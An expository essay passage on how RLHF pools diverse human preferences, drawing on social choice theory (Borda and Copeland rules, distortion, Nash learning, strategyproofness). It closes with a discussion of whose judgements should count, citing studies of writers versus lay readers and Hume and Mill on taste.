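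Majority voting is not the whole explanation. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of raters value answer a at 10 and the other 40% value it at 0. Answer b is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom value a at 0. Answer c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities agree with that order on every pair: a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%, and b beats c by 90% to 10%. Yet b has the highest Borda count, at 65% against 60% for a, because it beats c by so much. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

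Routine data cleaning would change the winner here. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace a split vote with the majority's verdict before they fit the model. The fitted score then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, and option a comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the shares of raters preferring one answer to another are enough to compute either rule, so designers could choose between them deliberately.

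### When comparisons reveal the average

The score fitted to pooled comparisons does rank answers by average value in some cases. Under Theorem 3.2, this happens when raters' deviations from each answer's average value are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The theorem also requires a mild condition that rules out odd distributions.

Suppose two answers have averages of 6 and 5, and raters' departures from each average follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. About 64% of raters then prefer the answer with the higher average. That answer also wins more often against any third answer, because it has the same spread and a higher centre. These extra wins give it a higher Borda count, so ranking by Borda count agrees with ranking by average.

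Random slips may nearly meet this condition, but differences in taste often won't. A rater who likes bullet points will value every bulleted answer more than the group does on average, so that rater's departures from the average are not independent. The student-aid example doesn't meet the condition because the departures differ between the two answers. Everyone is indifferent to leaving the information out, while including it is slightly worse for most people and much better for a few.

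Theorem 3.4 shows that no method can always recover the average from the same comparisons. Suppose half the raters value answer b at 3 points more than answer a, and the other half value it at 1 point less, so b is better by 1 point on average. Now suppose the first half value b at 1 point more and the other half at 3 points less, so b is worse by 1 point on average. In both cases, half the raters choose b and half choose a. A method that receives only these choices must return the same ranking both times, so it gets at least one of the cases wrong.

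These raters always pick the answer they value more, however slight the difference. Real people are probably less consistent when they care less, so their choices carry some information about how much they care. If the students chose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, those who lose 1 would vote against the aid information only 73% of the time, while those who gain 10 would nearly always vote for it. The vote against would fall from 80% to 58%, which is still a majority. More generally, Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data from just two raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, any method's estimate of average values can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

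Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any smooth relation between strength of preference and choice. In one of their proofs, we take any population, multiply all its members' values by 100, and add completely indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total. The average value of every answer stays the same, but 99% of the choices are now coin flips. With a larger factor, the data come as close to pure coin flipping as we like, whatever the original population wanted.

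The solution is to collect more than anonymous choices, for example by recording which choices came from the same person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each is, given some assumptions about their preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result, under different assumptions, that requires rankings of three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues also mention timing how long people take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

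Shirali and colleagues found another source of information in unanimous votes. Suppose five students face the same choice, four of whom lose 1 from the aid information and one of whom gains 10, and each votes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The odds of a unanimous vote for the aid information, rather than a unanimous vote against it, are e raised to the sum of the students' gains and losses. The sum is 10 − 4 = 6, so the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour, and they favour the same option as the average does. But only about one panel in 190 is unanimous. The researchers prove that with more than three types of user, any method in a broad class that trains the model directly must discard every split vote to find the right answer in the long run.

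One experiment tested training a reward model on unanimous votes, using a language model and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. This reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary one. To use this method in practice, a developer would need to know the user types and get a vote from each type on every pair.

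### Why a rater might misreport

A voter can sometimes gain under the Borda count by lying about their preferences, and reward models that follow it have the same weakness. Suppose A has 55 supporters and B has 45 in the earlier example with four answers. If everyone is honest, C still comes first, with 67% against 55% for A. But if A's supporters all claim to prefer D to C, C's Borda count drops to 48%, D's rises to 52%, and A comes first with 55%. A's supporters then get an answer worth 10 to them instead of one worth 4. They lose nothing by lying, since D is too far behind to win.

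If B's supporters misreport their preferences in the same way, everyone claims to prefer D to C. D wins with 67%, and all the raters get an answer worth 3 instead of the 4 they would have got by answering honestly.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how much damage raters can do by misreporting their preferences, and what must be given up to prevent it. They found that raters can gain by misreporting under two published methods designed for raters with diverse preferences. Under one of these methods, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that no one really cares about.

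The researchers prove that a method that never rewards lying delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Either can be terrible for most raters.

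They therefore propose a compromise that fits a separate score to each rater's comparisons, takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature, and allows cautiously for estimation error. The median limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating, as it does with numerical ratings. Raters then gain little by lying, provided that each supplies enough varied comparisons and that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. The second condition is a strong assumption for text.

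Raters could do all of this, but they may not try. A contractor paid by the hour may not care which answer wins, and would have to guess which answers are close rivals. Customers and political campaigners have more reason to try.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not try to recover the average. Their own repair, distributional preference learning, is meant to show designers where hidden context matters. The reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version this is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and in the other it is a set of probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons. The bell-curve version assumes that

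$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A wide distribution suggests that people value the answer differently. It does not mean that the model has seen too little data, and unlimited data would not make it narrow.

The researchers first tested this on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still its own number. Option 1 therefore has the highest average value, but it wins only about 55% of its comparisons, while option 0.79 wins about 89%. As the theorem predicts, an ordinary reward model followed the win rates. The distributional models gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8, where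 the raters disagree.

To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers use a measure of explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores across answers}}{\text{variance of the mean scores across answers} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

If the mean scores have a variance of 4 across answers, and the distribution for a typical answer has a variance of 1, then r² is 0.8. The model attributes the remaining 0.2 of the total variance to hidden context.

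They then applied it to a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison cannot tell which standard the rater was using, so the standard is hidden context. The explained variance fell when the researchers combined the two:

| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², ten-score version |
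|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The fall is clear in both versions, but the researchers had made the conflict stronger than it was in the original data. Most of the original harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could guess the standard from the prompt. The researchers therefore picked half the data at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel it by the opposite standard. The experiment shows that the measure can detect a conflict introduced deliberately, but not how much conflict an ordinary dataset contains. Values of r² are useful only for comparisons within a column, since 0.53 is the result for harmlessness alone in one version and for the combined data in the other.

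When the researchers ranked answers by a low percentile of each distribution instead of the mean, the reward models scored unsafe answers above safe ones less often, and their helpfulness judgements were almost as accurate as before. This cautious rule penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike, which is desirable when the objection is about safety. It would not help the low-income students, because showing the aid information has a bad outcome for 80% of customers and a low percentile would count against it, as the majority vote did.

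Later work has found limits in the distributions themselves. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons cannot fix the scale of a bell-curve model. Means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that 92% of raters prefer the first answer. Means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 predict exactly the same. (The r² measure is unaffected, because the change of scale cancels out.)

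They add two coarse judgements of each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 16% chance of passing the higher one. Only a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fits both figures. In their experiments, the coarse judgements came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale depended on those systems.

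A bell curve also has only one peak, so it cannot represent the ratings of an answer that half the raters love and half hate. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead train a network that can produce distributions of any shape. When they compared its output with repeated human ratings, the distributions tended to have more separate peaks where people disagreed more.

Even an accurate distribution of scores for every answer doesn't show how each rater's scores are related across answers. In the example with four answers, A and B have identical distributions, with half the raters at 10 and half at 0, but these don't show that the people who love A are the same people who dislike B. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that distributional preference learning cannot represent a rater having the same tastes from one comparison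 to the next, because it gives each answer a separate distribution. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a method that infers a rater's group from their choices. In a simulation with four groups, this method recovered what each group wanted, while distributional preference learning showed only that the scores were uncertain.

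## How far the pooled score can fall short of average satisfaction

In the student-aid example, the chatbot left out the information because 80% of customers found it a small nuisance, even though including it was better on average. Suppose the other 20%, who are low-income students, get 10 points of satisfaction from an answer with the information and 0 from one without it, while everyone else gets 0 with it and 1 without it. Average satisfaction is then 2 with the information and 0.8 without it, so including it would have made the average 2.5 times as high.

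Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge training methods by this ratio. A method's distortion is the worst ratio that any population of users can produce:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average satisfaction}}{\text{average satisfaction the method delivers}}$$

The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so no method is penalised for a shortage of data, and it measures each user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always achieves the highest possible average satisfaction.

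The ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. If every student got 10 extra points from any answer, the averages would be 12 and 10.8. The gap would still be 1.2, but the ratio would drop from 2.5 to 1.11.

Adding 10 points to one group's satisfaction with every answer changes nobody's choices, so comparisons cannot reveal the extra points. But it can change which group is worst off, and so which answer a rule that protects the worst-off group would pick. Shirali and colleagues use this to defend the average as the goal. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' satisfaction ranks the answers the same way no matter how many such points are added. Without a special reason to count some people more than others, the weighted sum becomes the plain average.

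### The loss that no method can avoid

RLHF fits one set of scores to everyone's comparisons. Gölz and colleagues describe these scores as the preferences of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose choices would best match the recorded ones. When 58% of the students vote against the aid information, the mythical user prefers to leave it out by about 0.34 points, a preference that no real student has.

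The size of the shortfall depends on how closely users' choices follow their satisfaction. The researchers apply the Bradley–Terry model to each user separately, multiplying the difference in satisfaction between two answers by a number β, which sets how sharply choices respond to that difference. (This is not the β that weights the KL penalty in training.) When β is 0, every choice is random, with even odds. When β is 5, a user picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99.3% of the time, and picks an answer that is better by a tenth of the scale 62% of the time.

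The model's logistic curve, or sigmoid, flattens as preferences get stronger, so it loses information about their strength. At β = 5, the strongest possible preference moves the probability of a user's choice 49 percentage points away from an even split, and a preference one tenth as strong moves it 12 points. Four mild users can therefore cancel out one passionate user, although their combined preference is only 40% as strong.

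Gölz and colleagues build their proof on such a standoff. Suppose about 20% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The special answer gives an average satisfaction of 0.2 and the others give 0.08, but votes split evenly between any two answers, so a method that gets one comparison from each user can only guess which answer is special. If there are many answers, it will nearly always guess wrong, and average satisfaction will be lower than it could have been by a factor of about 2.5.

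Making the mild preference even milder, and the minority smaller to match, pushes the loss up to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 at β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger values. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a smaller loss, however many users it asks.

Nobody knows the right value of β for chatbot answers. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the unavoidable factor is 2.34. They consider that factor quite reasonable for a worst case. If people always picked the answer they liked better, β and the possible loss would both be infinite.

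### What RLHF can lose

RLHF has a higher distortion than this minimum. Without a KL limit, strong optimisation moves all of the model's probability onto the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most the square of the minimum, and at least about β when β is large. Their formulas give these figures:

| β | Chance of picking the best answer over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | RLHF's distortion without a KL limit |
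|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.5 and 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | between 8 and 25 |

A KL limit can make the shortfall much larger. In the researchers' three-answer example with β = 5, about 94% of users value answer c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. The other 6% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Answer a has a higher average value than b (0.19 against 0.06) and wins 69% of the votes between the two.

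Suppose c turns up in the comparisons 20 times as often as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Both usually lose, but b gets 6.9% of the votes because a few users strongly favour it, while a gets 4.8%, so the reward model scores b above a. This ranking would not matter if the trained model could write c, which has the highest score and the highest average satisfaction. But suppose the starting model almost never writes c, and the KL limit stops training from making c common. Training then turns an even mix of a and b into nearly pure b, and users get about a third of the satisfaction that a would have given them.

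The loss in this example grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, the devoted minority is one user in 2,200 and the loss is a factor of 220. If a project also picks its pairs in a correlated way, so that some answers are compared with each other far more often than they would be by chance, the distortion has no upper limit at any value of β.

The loss is exponential only when the comparisons are full of an answer that the model hardly ever writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch is the cause. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores, and find that in a representative case its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. Here B is the logarithm of the largest ratio between how common an answer is in the comparisons and how common it is in the starting model's outputs. If that ratio is 20, B is about 3. If it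 is a million, B is about 14. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best distortion that any method can guarantee.

In the standard procedure, raters compare answers sampled from the starting model, so the mismatch should be small. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers can be less sure of this. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences". That seems a fair reply to the exponential result, but RLHF still incurs the loss that no method can avoid.

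### Replacing the score with a game

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the minimum in the table exactly, with or without a KL limit. It can do this because it does not assume that every answer has a score.

Scores put answers in a single order, and a group's preferences may not have one. Suppose three kinds of user rank answers X, Y and Z like this:

| Share of users | First | Second | Third |
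|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | X | Y | Z |
| 35% | Y | Z | X |
| 25% | Z | X | Y |

Each user's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with 65% preferring X to Y, 75% preferring Y to Z, and 60% preferring Z to X. A reward model has to break this cycle. It ranks Y first because Y has the highest Borda count (55%, against 52.5% for X and 42.5% for Z), even though nearly two thirds of users prefer X to Y.

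Imagine instead a game in which two players each choose an answer in secret and a random user votes between them. A player's payoff is the chance of winning the vote minus the chance of losing it. A player who always chooses X will lose to an opponent who has noticed and chooses Z, and the other two answers have the same weakness. The way out is to randomise, choosing X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%. Against an opponent who always chooses X, the player's Y loses by 30 percentage points and Z wins by 20, so the average payoff is

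$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-30) + 0.3 \times 20 = 0$$

The payoffs against Y and Z are also zero, so no opponent can beat this mix on average. Voting theorists call this kind of mix a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks that answer.

In Nash learning, the players are language models, and each must stay within the same KL limit. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers approximate the solution through self-play, training a model to write answers that people prefer to those of its earlier versions.

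The proof that this reaches the minimum distortion is short. The winning strategy gets at least half the votes against every permitted opponent, including the model with the highest average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues then show that getting half the votes guarantees a certain amount of satisfaction. For any two models π and π′,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\mathrm{Avg}(\pi) - \ell\,\mathrm{Avg}(\pi')\right)$$

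where Avg is average satisfaction. The ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β, divided by nothing else. If π is the Nash model and π′ is the best one, the left side is at least zero, so the best average is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash average. At β = 5, ℓ is 0.0987 and the ratio is 2.53. The proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, because a high Borda count shows only that an answer does well against typical answers, and typical answers may themselves be much worse than the best one. That is why the square appears in its upper bound.

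Nash learning has the best worst case, but it does not do well in every case. The student-aid example has only two answers, and the majority prefers to leave the information out, so Nash learning leaves it out too and falls short by the same factor of 2.5. It also only partly solves the problem of near-copies from the last section. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates do not affect a maximal lottery, but slightly altered copies can.

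### What changes when raters are identifiable

The minimum distortion applies to every method when each user supplies one comparison. If users supply several, it still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, because neither uses information about which choices came from the same person. A method that uses this information may be able to achieve lower distortion. In the example with the special answer, a user who picks that answer over one rival will pick it over another about 62% of the time, while choices among the ordinary answers remain 50/50. Pairs of choices from the same user can therefore reveal which answer is special.

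Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices to correct direct preference optimisation, which normally treats all comparisons as coming from one kind of person. Suppose half of users gain 2 points from an answer compared with its rival and half lose 1. The average gain is 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 57% of users pick the answer. An ordinary fit reads a 57% vote as a gain of only 0.30. The correction adds a term for disagreement:

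$$P(\text{answer wins}) \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,v$$

Here m is the average gain, v is the variance of the gain across users, and σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. With v = 2.25, a 57% vote implies an average gain of about 0.63, which is closer to the truth. Researchers cannot estimate v from anonymous comparisons, but they can if each comparison is paired with a second one from the same rater.

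The correction is only an approximation, and it fails when a few people feel very strongly. In the student-aid example, the average gain is 1.2 and the variance is 19.4, so the formula predicts that the answer with the information will get minus 16% of the vote. (The researchers' software replaces such values with a tiny positive number.)

The method from the previous section, which keeps only unanimous votes, can get the average exactly right, but it discards a lot of data. Shirali and colleagues conclude that developers who want an exact answer without losing so much data must train a separate reward model for each type of user, which takes extra training and storage.

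### Voting axioms and a defence of RLHF

Distortion measures a method by the satisfaction it delivers. An older approach in voting theory is to list axioms, properties that any reasonable rule should have, and check which ones a rule satisfies. Ge, Halpern and colleagues applied this approach to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They proved that the failure mentioned in the first section can occur: a reward model limited to a weighted sum of features can contradict a unanimous preference.

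Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens because the same weights apply to every comparison. Suppose two answers differ only slightly in length, and everyone prefers the longer one. If raters prefer a much shorter answer in most other comparisons, the fitted weight on length will be negative, and the shorter answer in the first pair will score higher despite the unanimous preference for the longer one.

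Ge and colleagues also proved that these models can contradict a ranking even when every majority vote agrees with it. Replacing each split vote with the majority's verdict before training fixes that problem but not the others. They therefore propose a rule modelled on Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins. Their rule is guaranteed to follow any unanimous preference and to put first any answer that most raters rank first.

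Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails such basic tests. They consider reward models that can give any answer any score, and find that the result depends on how many people judge each pair:

| Axiom | Several raters per pair | One rater per pair | Several raters, majority verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers X to Y, X scores higher | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
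| Majority consistency: an answer that most raters rank first comes first | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| Pairwise majority consistency: if all majority votes fit one ranking, the scores follow it | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Condorcet consistency: an answer that beats every other by a majority comes first | Can fail | Holds | Holds |

The middle column shows their defence of RLHF. When one person judges each pair, the winner gets 100% of the vote. An answer's Borda count is then the share of its rivals that it beats, so the Borda count and Copeland's rule give the same ranking. An answer that beats all its rivals gets the highest score.

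The assumption realistically describes how developers collect data, and it fits most of the InstructGPT comparisons. But the "majority" in these axioms is then a single rater's judgement. If 60% of users prefer X to Y, a randomly chosen rater will record Y as the winner 40% of the time, and the axioms will hold for that rater's choice.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but a reward model learns from thousands of prompts together. If a hundred people each judge similar answers to similar prompts, the model has to combine their choices much as if they had all judged the same pair, and the Borda count's failures probably reappear. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on raters, and recommend training on majority verdicts when several people judge each pair. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that raters agree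 on many tasks, and almost any rule gives the same result when they do.

None of the four axioms concerns how strongly people feel, so a method can satisfy all of them and still leave out the student-aid information. Xiao and colleagues also doubt that a language model should always produce the winning answer. If three people out of five prefer one answer, they would have the model write it 60% of the time. In the student-aid example, matching the 58–42 vote would raise average satisfaction from 0.8 to 1.3, although the rule isn't designed to raise the average.

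Dai and Fleisig argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) that theorems about voting do not transfer directly to RLHF, because the settings differ. Halpern and colleagues describe two of the differences. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model must generalise beyond its training data. An election also ends with the count, whereas a reward model's ranking is only an intermediate step, so a ranking with good properties can still produce a bad model. A flawed ranking may also do no harm if the model never has to choose between the answers that are ranked wrongly.

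### How large the loss is on real ratings

A worst-case bound does not measure how often a loss occurs. Researchers designed the populations in these proofs to make the method fail, and a real population may be very different. Measuring the usual loss requires knowing how satisfied people are with each option as well as which one they choose.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found such data in a coffee tasting where 3,369 people rated four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, gave some of these comparisons to the learning algorithms, and measured satisfaction using the ratings of the people whose comparisons they had held back. They assumed that everyone picks the coffee they rated higher, which makes β infinite, so the theory sets no limit on the loss.

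The measured losses were modest. The researchers compared the satisfaction of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, with what each group would have got from the single mix of coffees that suited it best. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group could have had 1.28 times the satisfaction it got. When all four coffees were served equally often, the figure was 1.12. Nash learning raised average satisfaction across the whole population but lowered it for several of the groups, because its guarantee does not cover individual groups.

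Their own method learns a mix for each group and blends the mixes for people who belong to more than one. If half of users love one answer and get nothing from a second, and the other half feel the reverse, any single mix gives an average satisfaction of 0.5, while a model that can identify each user's group can give everyone 1. On the coffee data, this method cut the figure for the worst-served group to 1.08.

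The researchers repeated the test with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing sixteen personas. The worst-served group's figure was 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.07 under the group-based method. Serving all six answers equally often gave 1.74, partly because two of them were factually wrong.

These ratios are probably lower than they would be under stronger optimisation, because the researchers kept every mix, including the ideal ones, fairly close to equal shares. They also did not test RLHF, so the figures do not show how much satisfaction RLHF would lose on the same data.

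## Choosing whose judgements count

In 2024 a pollster asked young Malaysians whether the country should keep its privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat all races and religions equally. Overall, 49% chose the privileges and 48% chose equal treatment, but 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, cite the survey to show that "Malaysian users" have no single preference for a model to learn. If a developer asked people to rate two answers about this policy, a Malay panel, an East Malaysian panel and a national panel could give three different results. A rule for pooling judgements cannot determine which panel to use, because it takes the set of judgements as given.

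### Five candidates

| Reference group | What the choice assumes | A case where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Their choices match those of the people who will use the answers | A contractor approves tax advice without having to file the return |
| The product's users | People approve of what helps them | A user likes a confident, wrong answer and never finds out |
| The general public | Everyone should have an equal say, including people who never use the product | Most people cannot tell whether a proof is correct |
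| Experts | Some people judge better than others, and we can tell who they are | Critics reward qualities that most readers don't care about |
| The single user being served | The answer affects nobody else | A landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant |

Paid raters are convenient because a developer can hire and train them and check their work. This also lets the developer influence their judgements, as OpenAI did when it told its contractors which qualities to put first. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that a few thousand raters, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, set the target for models that billions of people use. A broader panel would be fairer, but it may change the scores less than expected, since demographics explain only about 1% of the variation in people's judgements.

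Users know what they wanted when they asked, whereas a contractor has to guess. But the heaviest users supply the most ratings, and people like the landlord's tenant supply none. A random sample of the public would include people like the tenant, but also many people with no opinion.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Some of the clearest evidence that groups can reach opposite verdicts comes from a study of fiction writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Ernest Hemingway and Han Kang. For each imitation, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen, then wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer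 models have since replaced, worked from the same instructions.

Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation. Three of the trained writers and 19 lay readers with college degrees judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the test with 21 lay readers per pair. In all, 516 lay readers took part.

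| Share choosing the AI excerpt | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, according to trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, according to lay readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, according to trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, according to lay readers | 51% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. They divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, and this squares the ordinary odds. A share of 58%, for example, gives (0.58/0.42)², or about 1.9. The trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of the prompted models' prose looks like a preference of nearly eight to one, but it corresponds to choosing the human excerpt about 73% of the time. (The middle column of the table comes from converting the odds ratios in this way.)

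Lay readers judged the prompted models' prose to be better than the human prose, while trained writers judged the same pairs the other way. If a developer had pooled the votes of all 22 readers of each pair, AI prose would have won with 53%, because 19 of the readers were lay readers and only 3 were trained writers. If the two groups had counted equally, human prose would have won with 58%. Human prose wins whenever the trained writers have more than about 24% of the weight, and the developer can't determine from the excerpts what that weight should be.

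After fine-tuning, trained writers agreed with lay readers that the AI excerpts were better, though lay readers still favoured them by a wider margin. Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that only the trained writers minded. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers tended to reject the excerpts that scored as most machine-like, partly because of clichés, while lay readers did not mind them. The second test covered fewer authors and used only one underlying model, but that probably can't account for a rise from 27% to 58%.

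A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), compares the trained writers' reasons with those of 131 lay judges. Lay judges praised prose that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace was known for his long sentences, so a trained reader could count the length in the excerpt's favour.

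Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that differences of this kind explain why some studies find AI fiction better than human fiction and others find it worse. They start from the idea that each reader adds up a text's features with personal weights:

$$U_j(x) = \sum_f w_{jf}\, x_f$$

Here $x_f$ is how much of feature f the text has, and $w_{jf}$ is how much weight reader j gives it. Suppose one story scores 8 for readability and 4 for theme development, and another scores 5 and 7. A reader who gives readability 70% of the weight and theme development the rest values the stories at 6.8 and 5.6. A reader who gives readability 30% values them at 5.2 and 6.4. Neither reader has misread anything, and if the group has equal numbers of each kind, both stories average 6.0.

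To estimate what real readers care about, the researchers measured 17 features of 1,471 stories and trained a separate model to predict each of 101 readers' choices. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, cared about readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about themes, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course. But each of the five datasets had only one type of reader, so the clusters may differ partly because their members read different stories. Chakrabarty's study avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs.

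### Who counts as a good judge

When trained writers and lay readers disagree, some people say that the writers know better. The philosopher David Hume gives the classic defence of this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepts that beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a property of the poem, but he denies that everyone's feelings are equally good guides. He thinks ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as absurd as thinking a molehill is as high as a mountain. His standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of critics who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

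Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied, revealing an old key tied to a leather thong.

John Stuart Mill sets a less demanding test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To judge which of two pleasures is better, a person must have experienced both. The better pleasure is the one that nearly all such people prefer, and if they disagree, the majority decides.

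The usual objection is that picking the judges requires a standard of taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, earlier commentators found Hume's definition circular, because the best art is what true critics endorse and we recognise true critics by their endorsement of the best art. Later commentators see a regress instead. We could pick critics by Hume's five criteria, but someone would have to judge whether their perception was delicate enough and whether they had made the right comparisons, and we would need a reason to trust that person too.

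Hume himself asked how anyone could tell real critics from pretenders. He answered that whether someone has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

That reply works for part of the problem. A developer can plant an error in an answer and see which raters find it, or hide the source of a text so that reputation can't sway them. With computer code, running the program can reveal errors, as emptying the cask revealed the key. But the key shows only that the tasters could detect iron, not that iron makes wine worse. A reader can notice every cliché and still disagree with the trained writers because clichés don't bother her.

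Mill's test has a similar gap, because experience can change what people like. Years in a writing programme may teach people both to notice clichés and to dislike them, so their preference could be a product of the training.

Scott Alexander develops this suspicion on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compares expert taste to a priesthood's rules of ritual purity. The priests agree on the rules and feel real disgust when someone breaks them, but the rules may matter only to people brought up with them. He notes that sophisticated people admired ornate Beaux-Arts buildings in 1930 and would have laughed at them by 1950, too soon for human nature to have changed. Architects often hate each other's buildings, and socialists' arguments about which style was more "bourgeois" helped to shape modern architecture. He adds that experts have mostly done badly when tested by hoaxes and blind trials.

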